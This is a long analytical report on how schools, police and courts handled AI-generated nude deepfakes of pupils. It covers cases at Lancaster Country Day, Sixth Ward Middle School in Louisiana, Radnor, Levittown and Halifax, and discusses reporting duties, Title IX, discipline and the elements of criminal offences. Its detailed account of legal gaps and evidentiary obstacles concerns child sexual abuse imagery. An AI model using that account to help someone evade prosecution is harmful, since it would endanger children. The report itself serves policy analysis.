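Adams's analysis explains why prosecutors could not charge anyone at the school, but it is a much weaker explanation of why nobody there made a report. There is no evidence that officials in November 2023 checked the definition of child abuse against the list of offences and concluded that they were exempt, as Adams did a year later. Even if they had, the law did not forbid them to report. In June 2024 the school filed a ChildLine report about the same allegations under the same statute, so the lack of a duty was evidently no barrier by then. The changes since November were that the school knew more and a parent had gone to the police.

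In July 2026 the school asked a federal court to dismiss the families' lawsuit, arguing that the tip had gone through Safe2Say to the Attorney General's office and that this office counts as law enforcement. Its lawyer said the office could have investigated the case or referred it to local police and chose to do neither, according to WHP 580's *School Seeks Dismissal of AI Deepfake Lawsuit* (2026). On the school's account, the authorities knew from the start, and a report from the school would have given them no new information. This defence also does not rely on confusion over what the images were.

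In November 2024 a spokesman for the Attorney General confirmed to reporters that the office had followed its usual practice of sending tips "to the respective law enforcement or school personnel for review". The office may therefore have sent this tip only to the school, in which case the state left the school to decide whether it was serious. If the school then sent back findings based on a denial, officials at the school and in the Attorney General's office could each reasonably have thought that the other had dealt with it. That would be a failure in how the tip was routed, and it could have happened with a tip about drugs or a real photograph.

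The defence is less persuasive on what happened inside the school. The Attorney General's office could judge the case only on what it received, but the school was better placed to find out more. Its staff knew the pupils and could have talked to the boy's friends, at least some of whom had been in the chat group. If the families' account of the inquiry is accurate, the complaint stalled mainly because nobody looked for evidence.

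Some of their other allegations, if proved, would suggest that the school was protecting its reputation. They claim that the school discouraged pupils from talking to the police and withheld the yearbook and other information from detectives. They also say that when parents asked why the school had not acted, an assistant head told them that "boys will be boys". That remark would clearly play down a harm that the listener already understood. Adams's office found no criminal failure to report, and its statement did not address these claims.

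The Lancaster case therefore supports the missing-category explanation in one narrow respect. The reporting law had a gap, and a clear duty to report would have given staff a reason to call ChildLine in November 2023 and prosecutors a case if staff had not called. But muddled responsibility and a thin inquiry explain more of the six months of inaction. The school plausibly also wanted to avoid publicity, but so far that rests on allegations.

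### Probation and a lawsuit

The boys admitted in March 2026 that they had made about 350 images showing at least 59 girls under 18. Scolforo (2026), in *Two private school boys get probation for using AI*, reports that the judge unusually opened the hearing to the public and that more than 100 students and parents came. Victims described having to identify their faces in pornographic pictures for detectives. The judge put both boys on probation and ordered each to do 60 hours of community service, pay restitution and have no contact with the victims. If they stay out of trouble, they can have the case expunged after two years. The judge told them that adults would probably have gone to state prison.

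Because the boys admitted the conduct, no trial court had to decide whether Pennsylvania's older offences covered AI-made images. A defence lawyer said the "underlying legal issues" would be decided "on a different day in a different case". The claim that the criminal law was adequate therefore remains the prosecutors' view, although they did secure admissions from both defendants.

More than a dozen parents and their daughters sued the school and several unnamed AI companies in federal court in June 2026, as Law360's *Pa. School, AI Cos. Sued Over Deepfakes Of Female Students* reported. The second amended complaint, filed on 23 November, lists 13 students and 18 parents as plaintiffs. They accuse the school of negligence and of breaching Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. Title IX applies only to institutions that receive federal money, so the families cite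 the private school's use of a federal internet subsidy and a pandemic loan programme.

The families' claims avoid the gap in the reporting law that Adams identified. Under Title IX, they have to show that the school responded to sexual harassment between students with "deliberate indifference". Schools had the category of sexual harassment long before 2023, and because it is based on harm, it should matter little whether a picture is real or fake. The negligence claim relies partly on the allegation that staff were mandated reporters who should have called ChildLine, which is harder to reconcile with Adams's reading of the statute. A court could still find that a careful school would have done more than the reporting law required. The families also want a court order requiring the school to adopt reporting policies and train its staff, which would impose on the school the rule that the legislature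 had not enacted.

### What outsiders told the Stanford team

Two cases cannot show how schools usually behave. The broadest attempt to find out is a May 2025 Stanford University study by Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu. Pfefferkorn's policy brief draws on its interviews. The team found its 52 interviewees, most of them in the United States, through existing contacts or public contact details. Nine worked for non-governmental organisations, eight for online platforms and eight for groups that give schools online safety training. The others were seven academics, six current or former police officers, four state legislators or their aides, three employees of NCMEC, two other government employees, two victims, a victim's parent, a victim's lawyer and one teacher. Through public records requests, the team also obtained documents about incidents at five schools in four public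 districts, in California, New Jersey, Texas and Washington.

Researchers found that schools sometimes failed to report fake nudes to the authorities in time. Pfefferkorn gives three possible reasons: state reporting laws were ambiguous, staff did not know the law well enough, or, as some interviewees suggested, schools wanted "to sweep the matter under the rug". Some schools were also slow to act on a tip or paid more attention to discipline than to the victims. The general lack of crisis plans and teacher training probably made these problems worse.

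The first two reasons are easy to confuse, but a legislature has to amend an ambiguous law, while a training session might be enough for staff who do not know what the law says. Issaquah had some of both problems, since the law was unclear and an administrator apparently did not follow, or did not know, a clear district procedure. Neither remedy would do much about a school that wants to keep an incident quiet, though a clear duty to report would make silence riskier.

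The study does not show which reason is most common. The team was unable to interview any school leaders, the people who decide whether to report, so the suggestion that schools conceal incidents comes from outsiders. Some of them, such as police officers and victims' families, would mostly have dealt with schools after something had gone wrong. The documents have a similar bias because the researchers chose the five schools from news coverage, which may have missed a principal who called the police on the first day and helped the families.

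Later summaries differ on how often schools responded badly. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* says only that "some schools" made missteps. Four months later, in Stanford HAI's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?* (2025), Pfefferkorn said that schools' responses "often make it worse for the victims". The more cautious claim fits the evidence better, because the interviewees disagreed about how common the incidents were, and some had not heard of schools having the problem. Pfefferkorn suggests that schools may be handling cases internally, which would hide good responses as well as bad ones.

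Wei and colleagues filled a little of this gap by interviewing 17 middle and high school teachers from ten states in July and August 2024. Some said they would respond to an incident by turning to guidance counsellors, a code of conduct or a policy on sharing images, while others said their schools had no such resources. These accounts support the finding about missing plans. But none of the 17 knew of a case at their own school, so they could describe only what they expected to happen, not what a principal does when a report might bring in the police and the press.

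Both teams also reviewed news reports of known incidents, and Wei and colleagues had found about ten American schools by publication. Officials in at least one had delayed going to the police, citing confusion over whether they had a duty to report fake images. Ten or so schools is a small sample for a country with more than 54 million schoolchildren. Private schools such as Lancaster Country Day are especially hard to study. The Stanford team got its records from public districts, and most of what outsiders know about Lancaster comes from prosecutors, parents and lawyers on both sides of the lawsuit.

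## How schools investigated and whom they punished

If the families' account is right, the complaint at Lancaster Country Day stalled because nobody looked for evidence. At Sixth Ward Middle School in Thibodaux, Louisiana, staff and a sheriff's deputy searched for evidence within hours of the first complaint on 26 August 2025 but found none. That afternoon one of the victims, a 13-year-old girl, attacked a boy on the school bus. The school district expelled her, while detectives charged two boys with sharing the images.

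### Proving that a picture exists

To discipline a pupil over a fake nude, a school generally needs the picture or a witness who saw it, and evidence tying it to that pupil. Snapchat deletes messages seconds after someone views them, so an adult who opens the app an hour later will usually see nothing. The victim may never have seen the picture. Most of the pupils who saw it had received it themselves, and they may not want to admit that to a principal.

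Even after a picture is deleted from the app, whoever made or saved it may still have a copy on a phone. Police can get a warrant to search the phone. A principal can't, but in *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court let school staff search a pupil's belongings on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than police usually have to meet. That case was about a purse, and judges have since disagreed about when a school may search a phone.

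Staff who do find the picture could commit a crime by saving a copy, because it may be CSAM. In the Associated Press' *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025), Laura Tierney, whose company helps schools write social media policies, advises young people to note who is spreading an image but not to download anything. Louisiana tells its schools to do nearly the opposite. The Louisiana Legislature's *Bullying; definition; prohibition; notice; reporting; accountability*, a statute in force since June 2022, requires an investigation to include "obtaining copies or photographs of any audio-visual evidence". Legislators were presumably thinking of screenshots of insults and videos of fights. The Louisiana Department of Education's *Reporting and Investigating Bullying* repeats the requirement and makes no exception for sexual images of children.

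A fight is far easier to prove. Several people usually see it, the bus may have a camera, and a principal can keep the footage without legal risk. A phone ban violation is even easier to prove, since a teacher only has to see the phone. A school that wants to be sure of its facts before it punishes anyone may therefore punish the fight or the phone violation but not the picture.

### Sixth Ward Middle School, hour by hour

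*13-year-old girl attacked a boy* (Hollingsworth and Brook, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, gives the fullest account of 26 August. It draws on a recording of the girl's disciplinary hearing.

At about 7 a.m. she and two friends, one of them nearly in tears, went to the guidance counsellor about rumours of AI-made nudes. She had gone to support the others and did not yet know there were pictures of her too. None of the girls had seen the images. They relied on what boys at school had told them when they accused a classmate and two pupils from other schools of making the pictures and spreading them on Snapchat and possibly TikTok.

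The school began investigating that day. Nobody admitted anything, and the deputy assigned to the school searched social media without success. The girl's father spoke to the counsellor in the morning and was "led to believe that this was just hearsay and rumors". Meanwhile more girls were reporting that they were victims, and classmates were making fun of the 13-year-old's body.

In the afternoon she went back to the counsellor and asked to call her father. She said staff refused. One of her lawyers later told the school board that staff had answered, "We don't need to get parents involved right now", according to Louisiana Radio Network. She texted her father the word "Dad" and wrote to her sister, "It's not getting handled."

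At 2 o'clock the principal checked again and still found no pictures. About 15 minutes later the girl stepped onto the bus and saw the boy she suspected showing the images to a friend. She said fake nudes of her friends were visible on his phone, and a photo taken on the bus supports her account. The superintendent later told the school board that video from the bus showed at least half a dozen pupils circulating the images.

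She slapped the boy, who shrugged it off, and then hit him again. According to the principal, she asked aloud why she was the only one doing this. Two classmates hit him, and she climbed over a seat, punched him and stomped on him.

### What the officials said

In November the sheriff and the school superintendent published a joint statement, *Lafourche Parish Officials Provide Additional Information Related to Sixth Ward Middle School* (Lafourche Parish Sheriff's Office), to correct what they called rumours and misinformation. It gives the same order of events as the Associated Press account. Girls complained to a counsellor, investigators had found no image by the end of the school day, and the fight happened after that.

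The two accounts give different impressions of how seriously adults took the complaint. The officials wrote that the school and the deputy immediately began investigating, interviewed several pupils and contacted parents during the day. They said investigators were right to plan to resume the next morning and had no reason to delay dismissal, because nothing suggested that anyone would become violent.

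At the disciplinary hearing, the girl's lawyer asked why the deputy had not checked the accused boy's phone and why the boy was allowed on the same bus. The principal replied, "Kids lie a lot," and added that in 17 years they had done it all the time. This was a poor reason to doubt the girls in particular, because it applied equally to the boys' denials. The principal also knew that several girls were complaining about the same thing.

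The officials can reasonably defend how quickly they acted. Louisiana's bullying law gives a school until the next school day to begin an investigation, and Sixth Ward began on the day of the complaint. It is also plausible that nobody expected a girl with no disciplinary record to attack someone. But besides delaying dismissal, staff could have let her father collect her or put an adult on the bus, and they could have done either without deciding whether the pictures existed.

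According to the joint statement, a pupil's video of the fight eventually led investigators to the images. The video appeared on Facebook, where most people were outraged and wanted the school to punish those who had taken part. "In response to the video", officers took statements and obtained search warrants for phones and social media accounts. While doing so, they found AI-made nudes of eight girls at the school and two adults.

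So the evidence still existed, although adults looking on social media could not see it. A judge might not have approved a warrant based on what the girls had heard by mid-morning, and the bus ride gave detectives better grounds. Even so, by the officials' own account, the search that uncovered the pictures came from an inquiry into the fight, not from the girls' complaint. The sheriff had earlier described the inquiry a little differently. According to WBRZ's *Middle school student charged for allegedly sharing explicit photos of other students* (2025), detectives opened it on 26 August because boys had reportedly shared fake nudes on the bus.

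### The expulsion and the charges

The district sent the girl to an alternative school and moved to expel her for 89 school days, a full semester. On 15 September, the day of her disciplinary hearing, detectives charged the first boy under a 2024 Louisiana law with ten counts of unlawful dissemination of images created by AI, but the hearing panel still expelled the girl.

At the alternative school, she started skipping meals and did none of her online work for several days. Her father found her a therapist for depression and anxiety. Her appeal reached the school board seven weeks after the hearing. By then, she could normally have returned to her old school on probation, but the district wanted to keep her at the alternative school for another 12 weeks because of the assignments she had missed before her treatment began.

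At the board meeting on 5 November, her father said that what she did was wrong but that expulsion was far too harsh for a child who had never been in trouble. The superintendent replied, "we can be both victims and perpetrators". Newser's *Teen Victim of Fake Nudes Ends Up Getting Expelled* (2025) reports that some board members defended the expulsion, saying that violence is never justified and that she could have faced an assault charge. The board let her return at once, and she was back in class on 7 November. She remained on probation until 29 January and was barred from dances, sports and clubs during that time.

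Reports conflict on what happened to the expulsion. Louisiana Radio Network reported that the board had reduced it to a suspension she had already served. News Talk 96.5 KPEL, a local station, reported that the expulsion stayed on her record, which fits better with the probation.

The sheriff did not announce the September charge until 10 November, after the board meeting had drawn publicity. The sheriff said the girl would not face charges because of the "totality of the circumstances". In December detectives charged a second boy with the same ten counts, though neither charge is a finding of guilt.

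It isn't clear whether the school punished either boy. The principal refused to discuss it at the girl's hearing, and the district says federal privacy law bars it from commenting. A lawyer for the girl's family told CBS News, in *Louisiana dad speaks out after students allegedly shared "extremely explicit" deepfake*, that the first boy to be charged was never suspended or expelled and had moved to another school. The lawyer did not say who arranged the move, so it might have been a punishment, a precaution or his parents' decision.

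In their joint statement, the sheriff and the superintendent pointed out that detectives look for crimes while schools enforce their own rules, and that each works to a different legal standard. That difference makes the outcome harder to understand, because a school can usually discipline a pupil on weaker evidence than a prosecutor needs for a conviction. If detectives had enough evidence by mid-September to charge a boy with ten counts, the district should have been able to get enough for a disciplinary case, provided the detectives would share it. Perhaps the district did bring a case and privacy law keeps the result confidential.

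In November 2025 the family's lawyers said they would sue the district in federal court. Four months later the family was supporting new state legislation and planned to push for federal protections too, according to *Louisiana lawmakers push bills targeting AI-generated child sexual abuse images* (Curtis, 2026). There seem to be no news reports of a lawsuit being filed.

### The bullying rules Louisiana already had

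The missing-category explanation fits Sixth Ward poorly. By August 2025 Louisiana had made it a crime to share such images, and its bullying law was already broad enough for a school to use. The bullying law covers any "communication or image" that pupils send by text message, social network or phone, whether or not the image is real, and it applies on school buses. The Louisiana Department of Education's *Bullying Investigation Form* (2026) has a tick-box for "Sending degrading images" on the same page as "Hitting/punching".

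The law fits the case poorly in other ways too. Bullying has to be a pattern that a pupil suffers "more than once", at school or on the way there or back, and it must have a serious effect, such as physical harm, fear, or an environment so hostile that it interferes with schoolwork. At 7 a.m. staff had a rumour about Snapchat pictures that nobody in the room had seen, and a cautious principal could have doubted that there was any pattern yet. By the time the girl boarded the bus, a day of taunts and repeated sharing would probably have met the definition.

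Most of the law's protections also come late. A teacher or counsellor who learns of bullying must tell a school official the same day, and the school has ten school days from the written report to finish its investigation. Discipline for the bully and remedies for the victim come only after the school decides that bullying took place. A parent can demand a transfer to another school only after four reports have gone uninvestigated. The statute does not require a school to keep two pupils apart while it investigates, so Sixth Ward could have followed the bullying procedure exactly and still put both pupils on the same bus.

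Some of the safeguards would have slowed an inquiry into disappearing messages. Before interviewing a pupil under 18, staff must notify a parent, who may attend. If they can't reach the parent, they must try three times in 48 hours before going ahead. This protects accused children from pressure to confess, but it also gives them time to delete evidence. Anyone reporting bullying must use a form stating that the report is true, and a pupil who intentionally makes a false report faces discipline. Girls who honestly repeat a rumour don't break that rule, but some 13-year-olds might still be afraid to report one.

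Staff who know about bullying and do nothing risk suspension without pay, which should encourage them to use the procedure if they recognise that it applies. Staff in Lafourche Parish may have had little help recognising this. Hollingsworth and Brook found that the district's guidance on AI dealt mainly with academic work, that its cyberbullying curriculum dated from 2018, and that its training did not mention AI-made sexual images. The superintendent maintains that the district followed all its protocols for reporting misconduct.

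Rules against fighting, by contrast, needed no interpretation. According to the Cyberbullying Research Center, Louisiana passed a law years ago that let school boards adopt zero-tolerance policies on fighting and required pupils expelled for it to attend conflict resolution classes with their parents. Whether or not Lafourche Parish had such a policy in 2025, its staff would have been much more used to expelling pupils for fighting than for a picture.

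In 2026 the Louisiana Legislature added a rule that explicitly bars pupils and school employees from using deepfakes to harass or coerce a pupil, according to its *Résumé Digest Act 496 (SB 346)* (2026). The rule makes it clear to principals that the conduct is forbidden, but whether it was forbidden was not the main doubt at Sixth Ward.

### Why Title IX might have worked better

Title IX, the basis of the Lancaster families' lawsuit, can require a school to respond before anyone has proof. Under the federal regulations in force in August 2025, which date from 2020, that duty begins once any employee hears an allegation of sexual harassment. Telling the counsellor was enough, if what the girls described counted as harassment. To count, the conduct must be "severe, pervasive, and objectively offensive" and effectively deny someone equal access to education. That is a high bar, but passing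 round fake nudes of several girls would very likely meet it.

The school must then offer the girl "supportive measures", whether or not she makes a formal complaint. These can include counselling, timetable changes, closer supervision or limits on contact between two pupils. The school may not discipline the boy until it completes a formal process in which it presumes him not responsible. A different bus, or an adult on the usual one, could be a supportive measure as long as it did not punish him. Staff could have arranged either one at 2 o'clock, even while they doubted that the pictures existed.

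Neither the officials nor the family's lawyers appear to have described any Title IX response that day. Louisiana's recent politics may be part of the reason. In 2024 the Biden administration issued new Title IX regulations and explained that harassment could include sharing intimate images altered or generated by AI. Republican-led states fought the regulations, mostly over gender identity, and a judge blocked them in Louisiana that June. In *Louisiana State Superintendent Releases Statement on Federal Judge Blocking New Title IX* (2024), the Louisiana Department of Education told school systems to disregard them, as the state had been advising for some time. Another federal judge struck down the regulations nationwide in January 2025.

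None of this removed schools' older duty under Title IX, which never depended on how a picture was made. But staff who had mostly heard about Title IX as a fight over transgender pupils might not have thought of it when girls complained about Snapchat. That is a guess, and it may simply be that school staff don't think of Title IX until a lawyer mentions it.

### Beverly Vista

In February 2024, Beverly Vista Middle School in California promptly told police and parents about AI-generated sexual images of 16 girls. The school had no rule that specifically covered such images, but the district expelled all five boys who had made them.

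California's Education Code already let schools expel pupils for sexual harassment and for bullying, including bullying by electronic image. Both grounds are based on harm, so the district could discipline pupils without first settling whether the pictures were legally pornography. Pupils' disciplinary files are confidential, so it is hard to tell exactly how the district applied these grounds, but the case shows that a school could impose expulsion, its most severe penalty, under rules written before nudify apps reached classrooms.

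Beverly Vista and Sixth Ward may have responded differently as much because of the evidence they had as because of how seriously they took their pupils. Beverly Vista's administrators seem to have established quite early who had made the pictures, while at Sixth Ward nobody had confessed by the end of the first day and the girls had only second-hand accounts. The comparison is fairer from mid-September, when detectives had found the images and charged a boy. From then on, lack of proof cannot explain why the only pupil known to have been expelled was one of the victims.

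### Accused pupils and the risk of acting on rumour

The girls were right that the pictures existed, but they may not have been right about every boy they named, and the school could not have known either way on the morning of 26 August. Two of the three boys attended other schools, and the accusations were based on hallway talk. If the principal had suspended all three before lunch, at least one might have lost weeks of school over something he had not done. According to News Talk 96.5 KPEL, officials have also said that several pupils were reportedly circulating the image on the bus and that nobody had confirmed that the boy the girl hit was the first to show it.

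Fakes create particular dangers for accused pupils, because a pupil may have a copy without having made or spread it. A boy may have been sent the picture without asking for it, or a friend may have photographed the screen to help the victim, as someone on the Sixth Ward bus seems to have done. That photo became some of the best support for the girl's account, though taking it was roughly what Tierney advises against. Punishing everyone found with a copy would deter the witnesses a school needs.

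Publicity adds to the risk. Social media users first demanded punishment for the pupils who had hit the boy. By November, posts about the girl's expulsion were drawing threats against school staff and public officials, according to the sheriff's statement in Audacy. If a boy's name had leaked, he could have faced the same anger. Privacy rules frustrated the girl's family, but they also protected children who had not been convicted of anything.

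These are good reasons not to punish a pupil on a rumour, but weaker reasons for leaving things as they were, because supervising a bus does little harm to an innocent boy. If Sixth Ward made a serious mistake, it was probably to delay every step, even those that needed no proof, because no picture had been found.

Once a school has proof, fairness also depends on the size of the penalty. The suspension at Westfield reportedly lasted a day or two, Beverly Vista expelled five pupils, and Lafourche Parish expelled a victim for a semester over violence that her own father called wrong. The cases differ, but such large differences in punishment suggest that the penalty depended heavily on the district and on what it could prove. Criminal charges, whose use against minors is disputed, do not necessarily satisfy victims either. At Marvin Ridge Middle School in North Carolina, boys face juvenile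 charges over fakes made from a softball photo, but two mothers there still say the school and community's response has left their daughters isolated, according to Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026).

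## How police matched the images to existing offences

Police have to identify a criminal offence, whereas a school can discipline a boy for bullying without deciding what kind of picture he made. A detective looks for a statute that might apply, then for evidence of each of its elements, the separate facts that a prosecutor has to prove. If one element is missing, the charge fails, however strong the evidence for the others. In most serious cases, the detective also has to persuade a prosecutor that a conviction is likely.

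Laws on sexual images tend to have the same few elements, and a fake can cause difficulty at any of them.

| Element | What the prosecutor has to show | How a fake complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of image | The picture is the kind of thing the law covers | A law about "recordings" may not cover an invented body |
| Content | It shows nudity or sexual activity as the law defines them | Nobody can check a deleted picture, and a suggestive one may not qualify |
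| Person shown | She is real and identifiable and, for child offences, under 18 | The face usually settles this, but the body may belong to an adult |
| Conduct | The accused made, kept or shared it | Some laws cover only sharing |
| State of mind | The accused meant to harass, or knew she had not consented | He may have made it for himself or to amuse friends |

An officer who can't prove one offence can look for another, so a missing element often changes the charge without ending the case.

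### A "recording" of a person

Few courts have had to rule on these elements, because defendants in many of the known cases admitted the charges. One exception is *R v MSK* (2026), heard by the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia in Halifax, Canada. A man copied photos of five women from social media, used AI to make the women appear naked, and sent the results to two of them and a third person. All five were adults who had gone to high school with him. He pleaded guilty to criminal harassment and to sending an obscene picture, and prosecutors took a third charge, distributing an intimate image without consent, to trial.

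Both sides agreed that the accused had sent the pictures without the women's consent. They disagreed about the definition of an intimate image. Since 2015, it had required a "visual recording of a person" who was nude or engaged in sexual activity, and who had a reasonable expectation of privacy both at the time of the recording and when the accused shared it.

Judge Bronwyn Duffy found that the women had a reasonable expectation of privacy, an element of the offence, even though they had posted the original photos themselves. Someone who posts an ordinary clothed photo can reasonably expect that nobody will turn it into a nude, even when software can do it.

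The charge failed because the law required a "visual recording of a person". The prosecution had good arguments for reading that phrase broadly. Ontario's appeal court had accepted a FaceTime call as a recording, partly because a narrower reading would have tied the law to old technology. Officials who helped design the offence in 2013 had worried that altered images could give defendants "an easy defence", and advised against requiring an unaltered image. Law professor Robert Diab had pointed out that on a strict reading a man could doctor a real nude of his partner, post it, and say that the body was not hers.

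Duffy acquitted the man of this charge anyway. AI had generated the bodies entirely, and another Ontario court had ruled in 2025 that a woman's head on someone else's naked body did not meet the definition. Parliament was considering a bill to add deepfakes, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered them. Finally, people are entitled to fair notice of what is criminal, so judges resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused.

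The argument based on the bill is the weakest of these because, as the prosecution pointed out, legislatures sometimes amend a law only to remove doubt. Fair notice is a better reason, although the man had admitted two other crimes for the same conduct and could hardly have thought it was lawful. In Canada, criminal harassment carries a longer maximum sentence than the intimate-image offence, so the acquittal may have affected which crimes he was convicted of more than his sentence. The same ruling could have freed a man who sent such pictures once, to strangers, and never contacted the women.

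That bill became the Department of Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026), which received royal assent on 18 June 2026 and mostly came into force a month later. It makes distributing intimate deepfakes a crime (Antunes, *New law bars distribution of non-consensual deepfake imagery*). On 20 June, before most of the act was in force, Winnipeg police arrested a 17-year-old pupil accused of bombarding a teacher with explicit messages, some of which included AI-generated intimate images of her (Macintosh, 2026, *Teen charged for bombarding city teacher with disturbing images*). The charges include harassment and distributing intimate images without consent. Unless he also sent real images, the second charge could meet the same objection as in Halifax, though a Nova Scotia trial ruling does not bind Manitoba courts.

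### The same code when the victim is a child

Canadian police had a much better statute for pictures of children. The Criminal Code defines child pornography as a photograph, film, video "or other visual representation". A fake nude can represent a girl without being a recording of her, and the Provincial Court of Nova Scotia noted the difference in wording. Courts in Quebec and British Columbia had already sentenced offenders for deepfakes under the child pornography provisions in 2023 and 2024.

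Winnipeg police laid no charges after pupils at Collège Béliveau, a school for grades 7 to 12, reported in December 2023 that someone was sharing fake nudes of girls there. In CBC's *No criminal charges laid after AI-generated fake nudes of girls* (2024), a police spokesperson listed general reasons why charges may not follow, including problems with evidence, the victims' wishes, the chance of a conviction, and "the nuances of AI-related crimes and the law", but did not say which applied in this case. Police understood that everyone involved was satisfied with the decision, but one girl's mother told CBC that she was disappointed.

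Police may not have been able to prove who made the images, and the school division would not say whether anyone had identified the person responsible. A lack of pictures was probably not the obstacle, because the school had received some of them and officials planned to upload them to Project Arachnid, a Canadian tool that helps get such material deleted. Police also had teenage suspects, and a technology director at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had classed the images as CSAM, according to FIPA's *School division implements new policy after AI generated nudes made headlines*.

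The law may have looked less certain then. Suzie Dunn, a law professor at Dalhousie University, told CBC that the case exposed a legal gap and that the law behind the 2023 Quebec sentence did not quite cover it. But in the 2026 Halifax judgment, Duffy noted that Dunn and Diab both think the child pornography definition captures deepfakes. A lawyer could still dispute whether particular pictures meet the definition, since nudity without a sexual purpose is not enough.

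Police in the Northwest Territories used the same section of the Code in a 2026 case. In March they received a report that two youths had used AI to make other youths' social media photos appear nude, and had shared the results with each other. By 2 April a specialist child exploitation unit had arrested both, seized their devices and charged them with making, transmitting and possessing child sexual abuse material. In announcing the charges, the RCMP (2026), Canada's federal police force, stressed that the law applies to images "created or altered using AI". No court has decided the case yet, and these police had had two more years than Winnipeg's to learn about such images. Even so, the Winnipeg decision seems more likely to have come from doubt, weak evidence against particular pupils or reluctance to charge teenagers than from the lack of an offence.

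Spain's criminal code also defines child pornography broadly, to include realistic images of a minor's sexual organs or of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. In 2023, parents in Almendralejo, a town in the south-west, reported that fake images of their daughters were circulating in WhatsApp groups. Scottish Legal News' *Spain* reports that a youth court convicted 15 boys of 20 counts involving child abuse images and 20 counts of offences against the girls' "moral integrity", and gave them a year's probation.

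The moral integrity offence punishes degrading treatment. Prosecutors could probably have used it even if the victims had been adults or the pictures less explicit, because it depends mainly on what the boys did to the girls. A February 2026 report from La Moncloa, the Spanish prime minister's office, similarly found that deepfakes on social media could fall under the existing child pornography offences, possibly alongside moral integrity charges, though the government was also preparing more specific laws. Prosecutors can pursue the child pornography offences without a complaint from the victim. That could have mattered in Almendralejo, where one mother said many girls had suffered in silence because they were afraid of being blamed.

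### Levittown and the charges around the images

The man sentenced in New York in April 2023 for posting deepfakes of young women had done much else that prosecutors could use against him. The victims had all attended the same high school in Levittown, on Long Island. Long Island Business' *Seaford Man Sentenced to Jail and 10 Years’ Probation as Sex Offender*, which reprints the prosecutor's announcement, says he took photos from their teenage social media accounts, put their faces on pictures of other women having sex and posted the results on a pornographic website. He added the women's full names, addresses and phone numbers, and urged other users to harass and threaten them.

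The women did much of the investigating themselves. One went to the police in November 2020, and about 11 more did so between January and September 2021. All of them suspected the same former schoolmate, and some had been notified that he took screenshots of photos that later appeared, altered, on the site. Detectives carried out nearly two dozen search warrants on his devices and accounts. They arrested him in September 2021, hours after his last posts.

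He pleaded guilty to promoting a sexual performance by a child, aggravated harassment as a hate crime, stalking, and endangering the welfare of a child. The judge sentenced him to six months in jail and ten years' probation, and ordered him to register as a sex offender. The harassment and stalking charges applied because he had published the women's details and encouraged people to target them. Prosecutors would have had a much weaker case if he had posted the same pictures without names, even though the women's friends would still have recognised them.

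The child performance charge seems to have depended on a single picture. District Attorney Anne Donnelly said he was serving time only because investigators had found one image of an underage girl, according to NBC New York's *Battling ‘Deepfakes'*, which describes it as an image he had used in a deepfake. The prosecutor's announcement separately mentions a woman who found "a sexually explicit image of herself, taken when she was underage", so the picture may instead have been a real photograph. If so, he went to jail for a type of image that New York had banned long before AI, and the fakes alone could not have sent him there. That would fit Donnelly's statement, in LI Herald's *Donnelly proposes new legislation following Seaford man's sentencing for 'deepfake' porn*, that creating a fake explicit image was not a crime in New York.

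Other prosecutors have been more willing to charge the same offence. In neighbouring Suffolk County, a grand jury indicted a man for promoting and possessing a sexual performance by a child. *East Northport Man Indicted for Creating and Distributing Child Sexual Abuse Material*, from the county District Attorney's Office, says the alleged material included innocent photos of children that he had altered with AI. The charges are allegations and may rest partly on other images, but they suggest that the gap Donnelly saw was partly a matter of interpretation.

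New York later added sexual deepfakes of adults to its "revenge porn" law. Donnelly argued in a Newsday essay that this left children unprotected. The New York State Assembly's *Digital Alterations Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced that May, proposed new offences for sexually explicit alterations.

Federal prosecutors already had an offence that seems to fit Levittown. The morphed-image clause covers an adult if someone made the picture from a photo of her as a child. Prosecutors still bring federal charges over such images. In December 2026, a 67-year-old man from Bucks County, Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty in federal court to using AI to make child sexual abuse images with the faces of four real children (Thrasher, 2026, *Bucks County man pleads guilty to using AI*). But Levittown was a county investigation, and county prosecutors charge under state law.

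### Radnor High School

By December 2025 Pennsylvania had two laws that Levittown's prosecutors could have used. A 2024 law prohibited AI-generated sexual images of minors, and a 2025 law, as Public Source summarises it, made it a crime to create or share deepfakes with intent to mislead or cause harm. The case at Radnor High School, in the Philadelphia suburbs, is therefore a useful test of what changes when the offence exists.

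On the night of 2 December, five girls in their first year at the school heard from boys that a male classmate had made sexual videos of them. One of the mothers told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a boy had written in a Snapchat conversation that nobody should tell their parents (*Radnor and Council Rock students made AI deepfakes of classmates*). Neither the girls nor their parents ever saw the videos. The next morning the parents emailed the school to ask for an investigation, discipline, support for their daughters and an end to any sharing of the videos.

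When school staff started interviewing pupils, a male assistant principal interviewed at least one girl alone, although parents had asked the school to contact them before it interviewed the girls. She called her mother in tears and said, "Mom, they think I'm lying" (O'Halloran, 2026, *Mom, they think I’m lying*). According to another mother, the principal told one girl that the boys contradicted her account, and that her family would have to call the police if they wanted phones searched, because staff had no power to search them.

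The school reported the incident to police and child welfare authorities on the day administrators spoke with the families, according to a district spokesperson. That was much sooner than in Issaquah or Lancaster. The state's tip line, Safe2Say Something, also received two calls. After that, the main difficulty was evidence.

A week later the police chief, Chris Flanagan, said detectives were trying to separate rumor from reality. He said police had no copy of the video or any related images, and asked anyone who had them to come forward (O'Halloran, 2025, *New details about reported AI-generated video of Radnor High School students*). Parents said police later told them that the boy had admitted making videos of the girls dancing in thong bikinis. By then the app was gone from his phone, and police found no videos there.

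His admission was less serious than the girls' account. One girl had heard that the video showed her naked and touching herself, and her mother doubted that boys would have made such a fuss about bikinis. The difference affected which offence might apply, since a fake video of a girl dancing in a bikini might not count as a sexual image under the 2024 law, while one of a naked 14-year-old touching herself almost certainly would. To find out which account was right, police needed the files or some record of them.

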